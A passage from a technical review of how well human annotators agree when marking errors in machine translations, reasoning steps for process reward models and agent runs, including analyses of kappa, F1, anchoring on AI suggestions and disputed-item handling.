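Whether annotators worked independently probably matters most. Every figure above 0.6 in the table comes from a study in which annotators saw or discussed marks, or may have done so, before anyone measured agreement. Marks from an AI system can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites a 2025 experiment by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan in which ESA annotators who started from such marks ended up with 1.6 spans per segment instead of 0.5, and were more consistent with each other. The AI's marks may well have led them to real errors they would have missed, but also gave them the same starting point, so their agreement no longer shows what each would have found alone.

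When annotators do work alone, they can differ enormously in how much they mark. Kocmi and colleagues compared four groups on the same translations.

| Group | Errors marked per segment | Share minor |
|---|---|---|
| ESA, bilingual annotators | 0.45 | 63% |
| ESA, translators | 1.00 | 68% |
| MQM, new annotators | 0.53 | 67% |
| MQM, WMT's annotators | 3.37 | 67% |

WMT's annotators marked more than six times as many errors as the new MQM group (3.37 versus 0.53). If each span can match only one other span, F1 between the two groups can't exceed 2 × 0.53 / (0.53 + 3.37) = 0.27, even if every error the new group marked has a match. Both groups had experience with MQM, so that experience alone doesn't lead annotators to mark a similar number of errors. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to who the annotators were.

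Coverage figures hide this problem. WMT's marks covered 93% of an ESA group's marks, but the ESA group's marks covered only 29% of WMT's. The 93% is also inflated, because a segment counted as fully covered if the ESA group had marked nothing in it.

Agreement also tends to fall as the text gets better. Klubička and colleagues had annotators mark errors in the output of three translation systems. Kappa for whether a sentence contained any error was 0.80 on the weakest system, 0.67 on the middle one and 0.51 on the best. They think the errors left in a fluent translation are more debatable, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison because the systems' outputs differed in length. If they are right about the cause, agreement on errors in current translations will be lower than figures from 2018 suggest.

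Adding error types lowers agreement mainly when the score requires the types to match, as the figures for hotel summaries and images show. It is less clear whether asking for types changes which spans people mark. In the Apple study, character overlap was 0.43 for both the WMT23 data, where annotators chose among more than twenty types, and the ESA data, where they didn't assign types. The two datasets had different texts and languages, which could have masked a real effect.

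The effect of expertise is also hard to isolate because crowd workers and professionals rarely annotate the same material. The English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues is an exception, and its expert scored far higher than the annotators from a public campaign. But the expert still scored only 0.46, well short of 1, which suggests that hiring better annotators will raise agreement on translation errors but won't make it high.

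### Do annotators agree on severity?

Agreement on severity can mean that annotators who marked the same error gave it the same severity, or that annotators found similar numbers of major and minor errors in a text, regardless of where those errors were.

In Kocmi and colleagues' data from two groups of MQM annotators, 50.2% of all errors overlapped with one from the other group, and 23.7% overlapped and had the same severity. So when the two groups marked the same place, they agreed on severity only 47% of the time. Both groups called two-thirds of their errors minor. Two people who assigned severities at random in those proportions would agree (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time. On this evidence, agreement on the severity of a shared error was no better than chance.

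The same annotators weren't much more consistent with themselves. When they repeated the MQM task two months later, 29.3% of the errors overlapped with their earlier marks. Severity also matched for 58% of those overlapping errors (16.9% of all errors), barely above the chance level. The two groups agreed somewhat better on error type. Types matched for 48% of the overlapping errors, about as often as severity did, but fewer of those matches would be luck because there were more than two types to choose from.

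The Apple study's F1 scores allow a rough check of agreement on severity. If annotators always gave overlapping spans the same severity, the average of the scores for major and minor errors, weighted by how common each is, would equal the span-overlap score. If two-thirds of the errors are minor, as in the four groups above, the weighted average for the WMT23 data is 0.37, or 73% of the span-overlap score of 0.51. Annotators would then have agreed on the severity of about 73% of the errors they both marked, for a kappa of about 0.4. The same calculation gives 69% for the web text and 58% for the ESA data.

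These estimates could be off by several points because they are based on scores averaged over many language pairs and on the assumption that the share of minor errors is the same everywhere. They are still more encouraging than the 47% from Kocmi and colleagues, at least for MQM. Computing cu-alpha or gamma-cat with severity as the label would give a better answer.

Annotators usually match each other better on major errors than on minor ones, presumably because serious errors are easier to notice. In the Apple study, this held for both the WMT23 data and the ESA data. Kocmi and colleagues found the same pattern by segment. Recall between the two ESA groups was 85% for major errors and 68% for minor ones, and between the two MQM groups it was 63% and 44%.

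The web text is an exception, with 0.20 for major errors and 0.27 for minor ones. Major errors may have been rarer in those translations, which would leave fewer matches by chance, or annotators working in 70 language pairs may have drawn the line between major and minor in different places. Either way, the usual claim that annotators agree more on major errors than on minor ones doesn't hold for this collection, which covers the most languages of the three.

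### Agreement on counts and scores

Comparing error counts avoids the problem of matching spans. Two annotators who each mark three minor errors in a text agree perfectly on the count, even if they marked different words. Even so, in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, alpha on the web text was well below 0.667 for nearly all the language pairs, both for the number of major errors and for the number of minor errors.

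Disagreements about severity have a large effect on MQM scores, because a major error adds 5 penalty points and most minor errors add 1. If two annotators mark the same error but disagree on its severity, their scores differ by 4 points, as much as if one had missed four minor errors. Scores also depend on how many errors annotators mark. The new MQM annotators gave the English–German translations an average penalty of 1.2 points, while WMT's annotators gave the same translations 7.1, although both groups labelled the same share of their errors minor.

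In ESA, an annotator marks the error spans and then gives an overall score with the marks in view, instead of having the score calculated from them. An annotator who overlooks a small error, or is unsure how severe it is, can therefore still give a sensible score. In the tests by Kocmi and colleagues, the scores of the two ESA groups correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the two MQM groups. This comparison somewhat favours ESA, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in different orders.

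The groups ranked translation systems similarly even though they agreed poorly on individual errors. Thirteen sets of translations give 78 pairs to compare, and the new MQM annotators put 94.9% of those pairs in the same order as WMT's annotators did. The ESA scores matched WMT's order equally well. Each ranking averages over many segments, so an annotator's habit of marking many or few errors largely cancels out as long as it affects every system equally.

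## How far annotators agree on step labels

Published agreement on step labels ranges from a kappa of 0.12 to an alpha of 0.998. Agreement is sometimes higher than on error spans, as expected, because step boundaries are fixed and annotators can't disagree about where an error starts and ends. The range is wide partly because annotators can still disagree about what makes a step correct.

### What fixed steps settle and what they leave open

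Someone still has to divide each solution into steps, and where they put the breaks affects agreement. If one expert marks step 4 as the first error and another marks step 5, merging the two steps removes the disagreement without either expert changing their mind. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts identified the first error. The language models that wrote the solutions had put line breaks in inconsistent places, so some steps were fragments and others ran several inferences together. Zheng and colleagues removed the breaks and had another model insert new ones.

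Fixed step boundaries also don't settle how to judge a step that builds on an earlier mistake, such as one that correctly doubles a wrong value of x. *ProcessBench* avoids the problem, as Lightman and colleagues do, by collecting no labels for steps after the first error.

Stopping at the first error suits some tasks less well. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) labels every step taken by agents that answer questions by searching documents, because an agent can recover from a bad search by trying a better one. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also labels every step, because a chain of medical reasoning can contain several errors.

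Datasets also differ in how they label useless steps. The neutral label of Lightman and colleagues lets users of the data decide later whether such steps count as right or wrong. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, count redundant steps as errors, though they say redundancy doesn't affect correctness. *MedPRMBench* does the same, and gives the example of recommending an abdominal MRI for a patient who clearly has appendicitis. The guidelines in *PRO-Step* are stricter, with "bad" as the default label and "good" only for steps that verifiably help to answer the question. The same step can therefore be labeled correct in one dataset and wrong in another, even if every annotator follows the guidelines.

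People may also find redundancy slightly harder to judge. Song and colleagues had a language model plant errors in correct solutions and measured how well people identified the faulty and sound steps. People scored 80.2 out of 100 on redundancy, the lowest of nine categories, compared with 83.8 overall.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates success from efficiency. Annotators first decide whether a computer-using agent completed its task and, if it did, rate how well it avoided wasted steps. Labeling reasoning steps separately for validity and usefulness would similarly show which of these qualities annotators disagree about.

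### A ten-step example

Suppose annotators A and B read the same ten-step solution, and A puts the first error at step 4 while B puts it at step 5. Their agreement depends on how the labelling rule treats the other steps.

| Labelling rule | A's wrong steps | B's wrong steps | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps from the first error on are wrong | 4–10 | 5–10 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
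| Only the first error is wrong | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| Labels stop at the first error, so only steps 1–4 have two labels | 4 | none | 0.75 | 0 |
| The solution gets one label, the number of its first error | 4 | 5 | 0 | needs more solutions |

Kappa can depend heavily on how the steps after the first error are labelled. In a ten-step solution, annotator A puts the first error at step 4 and annotator B puts it at step 5. If all later steps also count as wrong, A calls seven steps wrong and B calls six, and they agree on nine of the ten. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78, which looks like good agreement. If only the first error counts, each annotator calls one step wrong, and they agree on eight of the ten. Chance agreement is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11, which is worse than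 chance.

The kappa of 0.78 overstates agreement, because A and B agree on steps 6 to 10 only through the rule that counts all steps after the first error as wrong. They may not even have read those steps. The −0.11 is also misleading, because it would be the same if B had put the first error at step 10. Under the rule, that change would lower kappa from 0.78 to 0.09.

Agreement over many solutions can be measured by how often annotators name exactly the same first error, or by an alpha that penalizes each mismatch by its distance in steps. The alpha requires a place on the scale for "no error". If "no error" comes after the last step, as in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the distance between two labels is the number of steps on which the annotators would differ if every step after the first error also counted as wrong. *ProcessBench* codes "no error" as −1 and the first step as 0.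 In an alpha based on these codes, "no error" and "wrong from the first step" would count as almost the same answer, so the labels need to be recoded first.

### Agreement on the first error

The highest figures come from BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset that Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. A language model solved simple puzzles step by step, and at least three people without special expertise checked each solution up to its first mistake. Alpha was 0.979 for sorting words alphabetically, 0.984 for arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects. Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them are usually unambiguous, so one should expect lower agreement elsewhere.

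Even this level of agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. Automatic grading marked the final answer wrong in 255 of the 300 arithmetic solutions, but the annotators found mistakes in only 238. At least 17 solutions were therefore marked wrong but have no labelled mistake. The grading required an exact match, so some of these answers may have been right but written in an unexpected form. If an answer really was wrong, several people must have overlooked the same mistake.

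Agreement is much lower on harder mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in each solution. They had a reference solution because, without one, they had hesitated over their labels when unsure of the correct approach. If they didn't agree, a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that ended up with a label.

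| Source of problems | Average steps in faulty solutions | First three agreed: faulty solutions | First three agreed: sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The experts agreed that a solution was sound far more often than they agreed on where a faulty one went wrong. One reason is that "no error" is a single answer, but an expert who thinks a solution is faulty can mark any of its steps as the error.

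The percentages in the table overstate agreement because they leave out the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed. The first three experts were unanimous on 66% of the labelled solutions, which is about 46% of all the solutions they read. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, and in a three-way split none does. Two experts chosen at random would therefore have given the same answer on 50% to 64% of all solutions, depending on how the first three split on the discarded ones.

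In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to science and logic problems and reported that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the solutions. This isn't comparable with the 66% for mathematics, because annotators who disagreed saw each other's labels and reasons and had two rounds in which to change their minds. The 76.4% also doesn't match the paper's breakdown by subject. The nine subjects have about 400 solutions each, and their agreement rates average 81%, ranging from 72.0% for mixed logical reasoning to 92.1% for inductive reasoning.

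PRM800K, collected by Lightman and colleagues, is much larger than any of these, but the main text of their paper doesn't report how often labellers agreed with each other. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, which measures agreement with the researchers rather than between labellers. The researchers deliberately chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best reward model had rated highly. The errors in these were probably hard to spot, so labellers may have agreed less than they would on ordinary solutions.

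### Labelling every step

The best evidence on labelling every step comes from *MedPRMBench*. Models inserted errors into 1,000 chains of medical reasoning, and two physicians independently labelled every chain, 5,763 steps in all. They agreed on 84.71% of the steps (95% interval 83.65% to 85.77%), with a kappa of 0.691 (0.669 to 0.713). These figures imply that chance agreement was about 0.50, so the physicians must have marked roughly half of the steps as wrong. If they had marked only a tenth as wrong, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.15.

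However, both physicians started from the same labels proposed by the system, and any label a physician accepted counted as that physician's own. This must raise agreement to some extent, as with the Arabic answers of *HalluTruthQA-4K*.

The kappa of 0.691 also doesn't describe the labels in the published dataset, which went through two more stages. In nearly all cases, a second physician checked the first one's labels. The researchers then kept physicians' corrections only if at least two of three language models supported them, which removed 1,600 of the 14,982 candidates. Some of the rejected corrections may have been right, particularly where a physician noticed something the models missed.

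For other datasets, researchers report only how often people accept existing labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of models that write software tests, the researchers inspected 450 step labels and changed 46 (10.22%). For *PRMBench*, five volunteers checked a tenth of the examples and accepted more than 92% of the planted errors as correctly made. Neither figure measures how often two people would give the same label to an unlabelled step.

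The headline kappa of 0.61 in *PRO-Step* measures agreement between two language models. QwQ-32B labelled the training data, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of 500 steps by the same guidelines. One step lacked a valid label.

| Kind of step | Steps | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91.00% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.11% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56.00% | 0.12 |
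| All | 499 | 80.56% | 0.61 |

Final answers were probably the easiest to judge because QwQ-32B's instructions included the correct answer. For a reasoning step, the models had to decide whether it added new and useful information, a judgment that Kim and colleagues consider inherently subjective. Fifty steps are too few for a precise estimate, and by a rough calculation, the true kappa for reasoning steps could be from about −0.16 to 0.40. Reasoning steps also make up only 0.5% of the training data, so poor labels on them would have little effect on this reward model.

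The researchers also checked 50 of the agents' runs themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. This figure measures agreement between people and a model, so *PRO-Step* provides no evidence of how well people agree with each other.

### How the model of chance changes kappa

In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators what stage an activity in a photograph had reached, for example whether a tool had touched an object yet. On 120 examples with two annotators each, raw agreement averaged 86%. They set chance agreement at 0.50 because each photograph presents a choice between two neighbouring stages. That gives (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72, which they report as Cohen's kappa.

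Cohen's kappa normally estimates chance agreement from the annotators' own label rates, which could give a very different result. If both annotators had used one of two labels 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa would be 0.56. At 90%, kappa would be 0.22. The 86% agreement is also an average over several kinds of label, some of which Dai and colleagues acknowledge are unevenly distributed. Their 95% interval for kappa, 0.60 to 0.84, reflects the small sample but not the uncertainty about chance agreement.

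Fixing chance agreement at 0.50 is especially misleading for step labels when errors are rare. In the ten-step example, if A and B each mark only the first error they find, it would raise kappa from −0.11 to 0.60, even though they marked different steps.

### Agreement on agents' runs

An agent's failure often extends over several steps, so annotators have to decide where it starts and ends. For *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the ranges of steps in which agents failed at six kinds of task. Two ranges counted as a match if their IoU, measured in steps, was at least 0.5. F1 for the location of failures ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, and kappa for the type of failure from 0.23 to 0.64.

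A kappa of 0.23 is low by any usual standard, although *BenchTrace* describes this agreement as generally high. The comparison also favoured agreement, because both models started from the same draft annotation and the scores cover only failures that both marked as central to the outcome.

Annotators have an easier task when they don't have to locate the error. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators decided which of 17 kinds of error occurred anywhere in an agent's run. They agreed on 85.0% of the 347 yes-or-no decisions that passed a screening for common evidence. Most runs probably contain only a few of the 17 kinds, so in many of these cases they may have agreed that an error was absent.

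Annotators can disagree even on whether an agent succeeded. For *OSReward*, three people independently judged each run, and the final dataset has 1,019 runs. Most of the 284 runs in its subset of hard cases are ones on which the annotators disagreed, so they must have disagreed on at least 14% of the dataset.

### What happens to disputed items

Researchers have to decide what to do with items on which annotators disagree, and their decisions affect how difficult the published dataset is.

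| Dataset | Raters | Reported agreement | Treatment of disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake, by Tyen and colleagues | at least three people | alpha 0.979–0.998 | majority label |
| *ProcessBench* | three to five experts | first three unanimous on 47.8–95.9%, by subset | no label without three matching answers; about 30% discarded |
| *LSR-Ben* | three people, after discussion in writing | unanimous on 76.4% | majority label; about 15% discarded, including some for a wrong final answer with no labelled error |
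| *MedPRMBench* | two physicians per chain | kappa 0.691 | second physician's check, then a vote by models; 1,600 discarded |
| *PRO-Step* | two language models | kappa 0.61 | QwQ-32B's labels used for training |
| *Seeing Is Not Enough* | two people | 0.72, with chance fixed at 0.50 | third reviewer's decision |
| *OSReward* | three people | unanimous on at most about 86%, inferred from the hard subset | joint decision by two senior reviewers; poor-quality runs discarded |

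Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but the dataset less representative. *ProcessBench* excludes the 30% of solutions on which experts couldn't agree, so a process reward model's score there probably overstates how well it would do on unfiltered solutions. *OSReward* kept many of the disputed runs, so its results give some idea of how large this effect could be. Leading models judged the full set of runs reasonably well, but on the hard subset the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%.

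## Three explanations of low agreement: missed errors, loose boundaries, real differences of judgement

Whether to discard disputed items depends on why annotators disagree. They may miss errors that they would accept if someone pointed them out, notice the same error but mark different words, or read the same words carefully and reach different verdicts. A single agreement score doesn't distinguish these cases.

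### Missed errors

Suppose a text contains 100 real errors. Each annotator finds any given error with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and never marks anything false. Two annotators then mark about 60 errors each, with about 36 in common, so F1 is about 2 × 36 / 120 = 0.6. Their agreement looks mediocre because each misses errors the other finds, even though they have no conflicting opinions.

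In this model, F1 equals the probability that an annotator finds an error. The table shows how many errors three annotators would find if we count those marked by at least two of them (majority) or by any of them (union).

| Chance that one annotator finds an error | F1 between two annotators | Found by majority of three | Found by union of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 65% | 94% |
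| 0.4 | 0.4 | 35% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 22% | 66% |

Independent annotators of translations usually reach an F1 of 0.3 to 0.5. If missed errors were the whole explanation for this low agreement, a majority vote would be a bad way to combine their marks, because at an F1 below 0.5 the majority of three finds fewer errors than one annotator working alone.

The union also keeps every false mark. If each annotator in the 0.6 row also makes 20 false marks that nobody else makes, F1 falls to 0.45. The union then contains 94 real errors and 60 false marks, while the majority still contains 65 real errors and no false marks.

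Errors also differ in how easy they are to find. If all annotators find the same half of the errors, and each finds any given error in the other half with probability 0.2, each annotator still finds 60% overall. But F1 rises to 0.87, and three annotators together find only 74% of the errors. Annotators can therefore agree well and still miss many of the same errors.

Kocmi and colleagues checked how often annotators miss an obvious error. They replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". MQM annotators marked the damaged part 76% of the time, and ESA annotators 56%. Most real translation errors are much subtler, so annotators plausibly catch 60% of them or fewer.

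ESA annotators scored the original above the damaged version 86% of the time, so some of them probably noticed the nonsense without marking it. If annotators who hadn't noticed it still scored the original higher half the time by chance, annotators noticed it about 72% of the time. An unmarked error therefore doesn't always mean the annotator failed to see it.

Missed errors may also explain why WMT's annotators marked more than six times as many errors as a new MQM group did on the same translations. Minor errors made up 67% of the marks in both groups. That share would probably be higher for WMT's annotators if they had marked more errors only because they were stricter about small faults. The equal shares suggest that the new group also missed many serious errors, unless the two groups distinguished minor from major errors differently.

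### What a second look finds

If annotators miss errors, a second look should find some of them. Riley and colleagues tested this by giving finished MQM annotations to professional translators, who could delete, change or add marks. The study used news texts from WMT's 2023 data, with 16 English translations of each Chinese text and 13 German translations of each English text.

Three translators first marked each text separately. One of them, chosen at random, then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also reviewed marks from automatic systems, one that prompts GPT-4 and one based on a fine-tuned Gemini model. Reviewers didn't know where the marks came from.

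The table gives each action as a percentage of the marks the reviewer started with. The first number in each cell is for Chinese–English and the second is for English–German.

| Source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 10.9; 10.2 | 7.8; 6.4 | 81.3; 83.4 | 30.1; 41.0 |
| Another translator | 25.3; 20.9 | 12.8; 11.7 | 61.9; 67.3 | 59.2; 54.6 |
| An automatic system | 28.7; 24.9 | 23.3; 27.6 | 48.0; 47.5 | 173.8; 202.1 |

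The additions are the best evidence for missed errors. Even translators who reviewed their own annotations added 30% to 41% as many errors as they had marked the first time. In the simple model, a second look adds 1 − p times as many errors as the first look found, where p is the chance of finding an error in one look. These translators would have found about 59% to 70% of the errors in one look. The estimate leaves out errors that a translator would overlook every time, and it counts every addition as a real error.

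The deletions show that the model's other assumption, that nobody marks anything false, is wrong. Translators removed about a tenth of their own marks.

Reviewing also raised agreement between translators. Riley and colleagues compared the translator who reviewed their own marks with the two who reviewed each other's, using character F1, with half credit when severities differ.

| Which marks went through a review | Chinese–English | English–German |
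|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 0.306–0.322 | 0.324–0.348 |
| Only those of the translator who worked alone | 0.321–0.340 | 0.346–0.364 |
| Only those of the two who swapped | 0.344–0.354 | 0.352–0.362 |
| Both sides' | 0.359–0.372 | 0.384–0.394 |

The small increase is the main evidence that missed errors don't fully explain the low agreement. If translators find 59% to 70% of errors in one look and disagree about nothing else, F1 should start at 0.59 to 0.70. It started at about half that and rose no higher than 0.394 after a second look. The half-credit rule explains some of the gap. The rest must come from errors that some translators never notice, differences over boundaries, and real differences of judgement.

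### Better labels or anchoring?

Riley and colleagues take the higher agreement as a sign of better annotations. Agreement could also rise because reviewers leave doubtful marks unchanged. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen.

In their design, the translator on one side of the comparison never saw marks from the two on the other side, so the two sides couldn't agree through copying, the simplest form of anchoring.

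The higher F1 could still be partly due to chance, because reviewers added more marks than they deleted. In English–German, the number of marks rose by about a third. If each translator had originally marked a tenth of the text, the extra marks would raise F1 by about 0.02 even if the marking was no better than before. F1 rose by about 0.05 on average, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the increase. The translators also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equally good. For English–German, that agreement rose from about 0.57 to 0.65.

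Riley and colleagues tested whether reviewers trusted the existing marks too much by adding false ones to one document in each language pair. They picked one or two words that none of the three translators had marked and labelled them as a major error of a random type. Reviewers kept 12.8% of these false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few reviewers kept far more than the rest, including one English–German reviewer who kept 78.8%.

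Most reviewers were therefore checking the marks properly, but a random false error is easy to reject. Reviewers may be less critical of a plausible mark from a colleague or a good automatic system.

A stricter test is to have judges choose the better labels without knowing how they were produced. Berzak, Huang and colleagues did this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), using grammatical labels on 360 sentences by learners of English. Some reviewers corrected labels that a person had written from scratch, and others corrected the output of one of two automatic parsers. Where the results differed, a blind judge chose between them.

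The judges preferred the labels that had started with a person 57% to 64% of the time. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers proposed, the judges preferred the person's version 74% to 85% of the time, so anchoring made these labels worse.

Anchoring can also make people agree when they start from different automatic suggestions. In the same study, each parser scored better against corrected output from the other parser than against labels that a person had drafted. The two parsers shared some mistakes, and the reviewers left them uncorrected. Two language models could also share mistakes, so agreement between people who reviewed different models' marks is weaker evidence of quality than it looks.

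Riley and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing translators who started from automatic marks with translators who had seen only human marks. They measured each group's agreement with a translator who had reviewed their own work. Starting from automatic marks raised this agreement from 0.384 to 0.401 in English–German but left it at 0.337 in Chinese–English.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found evidence that suggestions can make annotators more attentive. They gave ESA annotators error marks from GPT-4 and planted nonsense phrases that the system left unmarked. Annotators with suggestions marked 71% of these phrases, compared with 56% for those without. Annotators with suggestions also became more suspicious after such an obvious omission, accepting 73% of suggestions in the next document, down from 84% in the document before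 it.

But these annotators also ended up with more than three times as many marks as those without suggestions, close to the number the system had proposed. Either annotators working alone miss most errors, or annotators who see suggestions accept many marks they wouldn't have made themselves. The planted phrases can't show which, because they test whether annotators find unmarked errors, not whether they reject bad suggestions.

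### Loose boundaries

Annotators can find the same error but mark different spans for it, as may have happened with the nested marks in Mu-SHROOM. If most disagreement is of this kind, annotators agree about the errors, and a low score mainly reflects vague instructions about where a span should end.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) offers the largest set of evidence for this view. It combines six datasets, 6,461 examples in all, in which people marked false or unsupported statements in model output. A detector based on GPT-5-mini had an average F1 of only 0.498 over tokens (words or parts of words), but its marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human spans, or 74.9%. Huang and Lane conclude that many apparent detection errors are disagreements over boundaries.

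However, the boundaries differed a lot. The detector's spans were on average 23 words longer than the human ones when it marked too much, and 31 words shorter when it marked too little. A span with 23 extra words could easily cover a separate claim, and long spans overlap with more human marks by chance. The 74.9% also leaves out anything that only the detector marked.

The detector missed the other 2,524 human spans completely. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of these as mistakes by the human annotators. If that is right, about 16% of human spans in the benchmark are false, which would lower agreement even if annotators never missed an error. But nobody checked these classifications by hand, and GPT-5.4 may miss the same errors as the detector because the two models are from the same family.

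SHAM-Bench compares a model with human labels, so it is only indirect evidence about how people differ from each other. It does show that datasets use different standards, since some guidelines require the shortest possible span and others allow longer ones. Annotators marked 3% of the words as hallucinated in one collection of summaries and 46.6% in another, although the summaries also came from very different models.

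One remedy for loose boundaries is to divide the text in advance, so that annotators only have to judge each piece. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared judgements of whole summaries with judgements of single clauses, using 120 long summaries of stories and biomedical articles. In the first version, three annotators scored how faithful a summary was to its source. In the second, three annotators judged every clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses.

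On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from an average of 14.0 to 7.8 across the study's three sets of summaries. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend judging clauses.

Averaging could produce much of this improvement by itself. Suppose annotators label 20 clauses at random, calling each faithful with probability 0.8. Their summary scores would have a standard deviation of only about 9 points, even though they agreed on individual clauses no better than chance. The fall from 14.0 to 7.8 therefore doesn't prove that people agreed about which clauses were wrong. In the version with larger units, annotators gave an overall score instead of marking spans, so the experiment also didn't test boundaries directly.

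*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) measured boundaries and labels separately. Eighteen people divided surveillance videos into events and labelled them, sometimes starting from a model's suggestions. Average chance-corrected agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 without suggestions to 0.67 with them.

Starting from the same suggestions mostly changed where annotators placed boundaries. The spread of the times at which they ended the same event fell from 2.10 to 1.21, while the variety of labels barely changed. Annotators also differed more in how many events they marked, so sharing suggestions didn't bring them to agree on whether to split or merge events.

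One would expect this if boundary differences were mostly arbitrary, but anchoring would also pull everyone's boundaries towards the suggested ones. Annotators moved the boundaries of 65% of the suggested events and changed the labels of 50%, so they weren't simply accepting the suggestions. Gutiérrez and colleagues still say subtler anchoring is possible.

### Real differences of judgement

Some disagreements may remain even when annotators see every error and agree on the boundaries. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. For example, a phrase can be ambiguous, or several labels can be correct. On this view, merging the labels into one answer discards information.

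*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports this view with a statistical model that separates the difficulty of each item from the habits of each annotator and from how particular pairs of annotators align. In its case study, annotators had stable tendencies, and certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed. Difficult items were not the main source of disagreement.

Stable tendencies don't prove that both annotators are right, because an annotator who always overlooks punctuation errors or has misunderstood the guidelines is also consistent.

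*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats very low span agreement as useful. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote pairs of long answers to difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators marked what they liked and disliked in each answer, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer.

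All four annotators annotated the same 100 items. Kappa was 0.47 for which answer was better, and agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues are not worried by this, because nobody had asked annotators to mark every good or bad passage, and an annotator might endorse a colleague's marks if asked. They therefore treat the differences as information about the range of human preferences.

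The argument treats two kinds of disagreement as one. If annotators would endorse each other's marks, they share the same judgements and marked different examples, which is much closer to missing errors than to differing in preference. Annotators were also instructed to choose spans that would help another person check their opinion quickly, which encouraged them to mark only a few. Nobody asked them whether they accepted each other's marks, so the study doesn't establish which kind of disagreement it found.

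The spans were still useful for training. The same Llama model rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite and the version before it formed a training pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers, one for each disliked passage. CH-Wang and colleagues trained versions of the model on different kinds of pairs, had people compare the versions' answers, and summarized the results as Elo ratings, which estimate a model's strength from its wins and losses.

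| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| The better and worse of two original answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each edit and the next, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Each edit and the next | 1,303 | 1634 |

A gap of 169 points means the model trained on all the edits should beat the one trained on ordinary preference pairs about 73% of the time. Marking the spans made annotation only 9% slower than choosing the better answer.

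The human comparison covers only 263 judgements on 40 questions, and the 95% interval for that gap is 4 to 247 points. An automatic judge gave a similar result on more questions, with scores of 1629 and 1376 and an interval of 207 to 291 points for the gap.

The gain could come from the rewriting rather than from people's choice of spans, because CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test a model that chose its own passages to rewrite. Feedback also wasn't the only difference between the models trained on edits and the one trained on ordinary pairs, since only the former had first learned to imitate the final rewrites. That extra step alone gave a rating of only 1377, so it probably doesn't explain the gap by itself.

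The study did not vary how much annotators agreed. Each chain of edits used one person's marks, and a model trained only on passages that several people disliked might have done better or worse. The results show that people who disagree about spans can still provide useful feedback, but not that their disagreement helps.

### Telling the explanations apart

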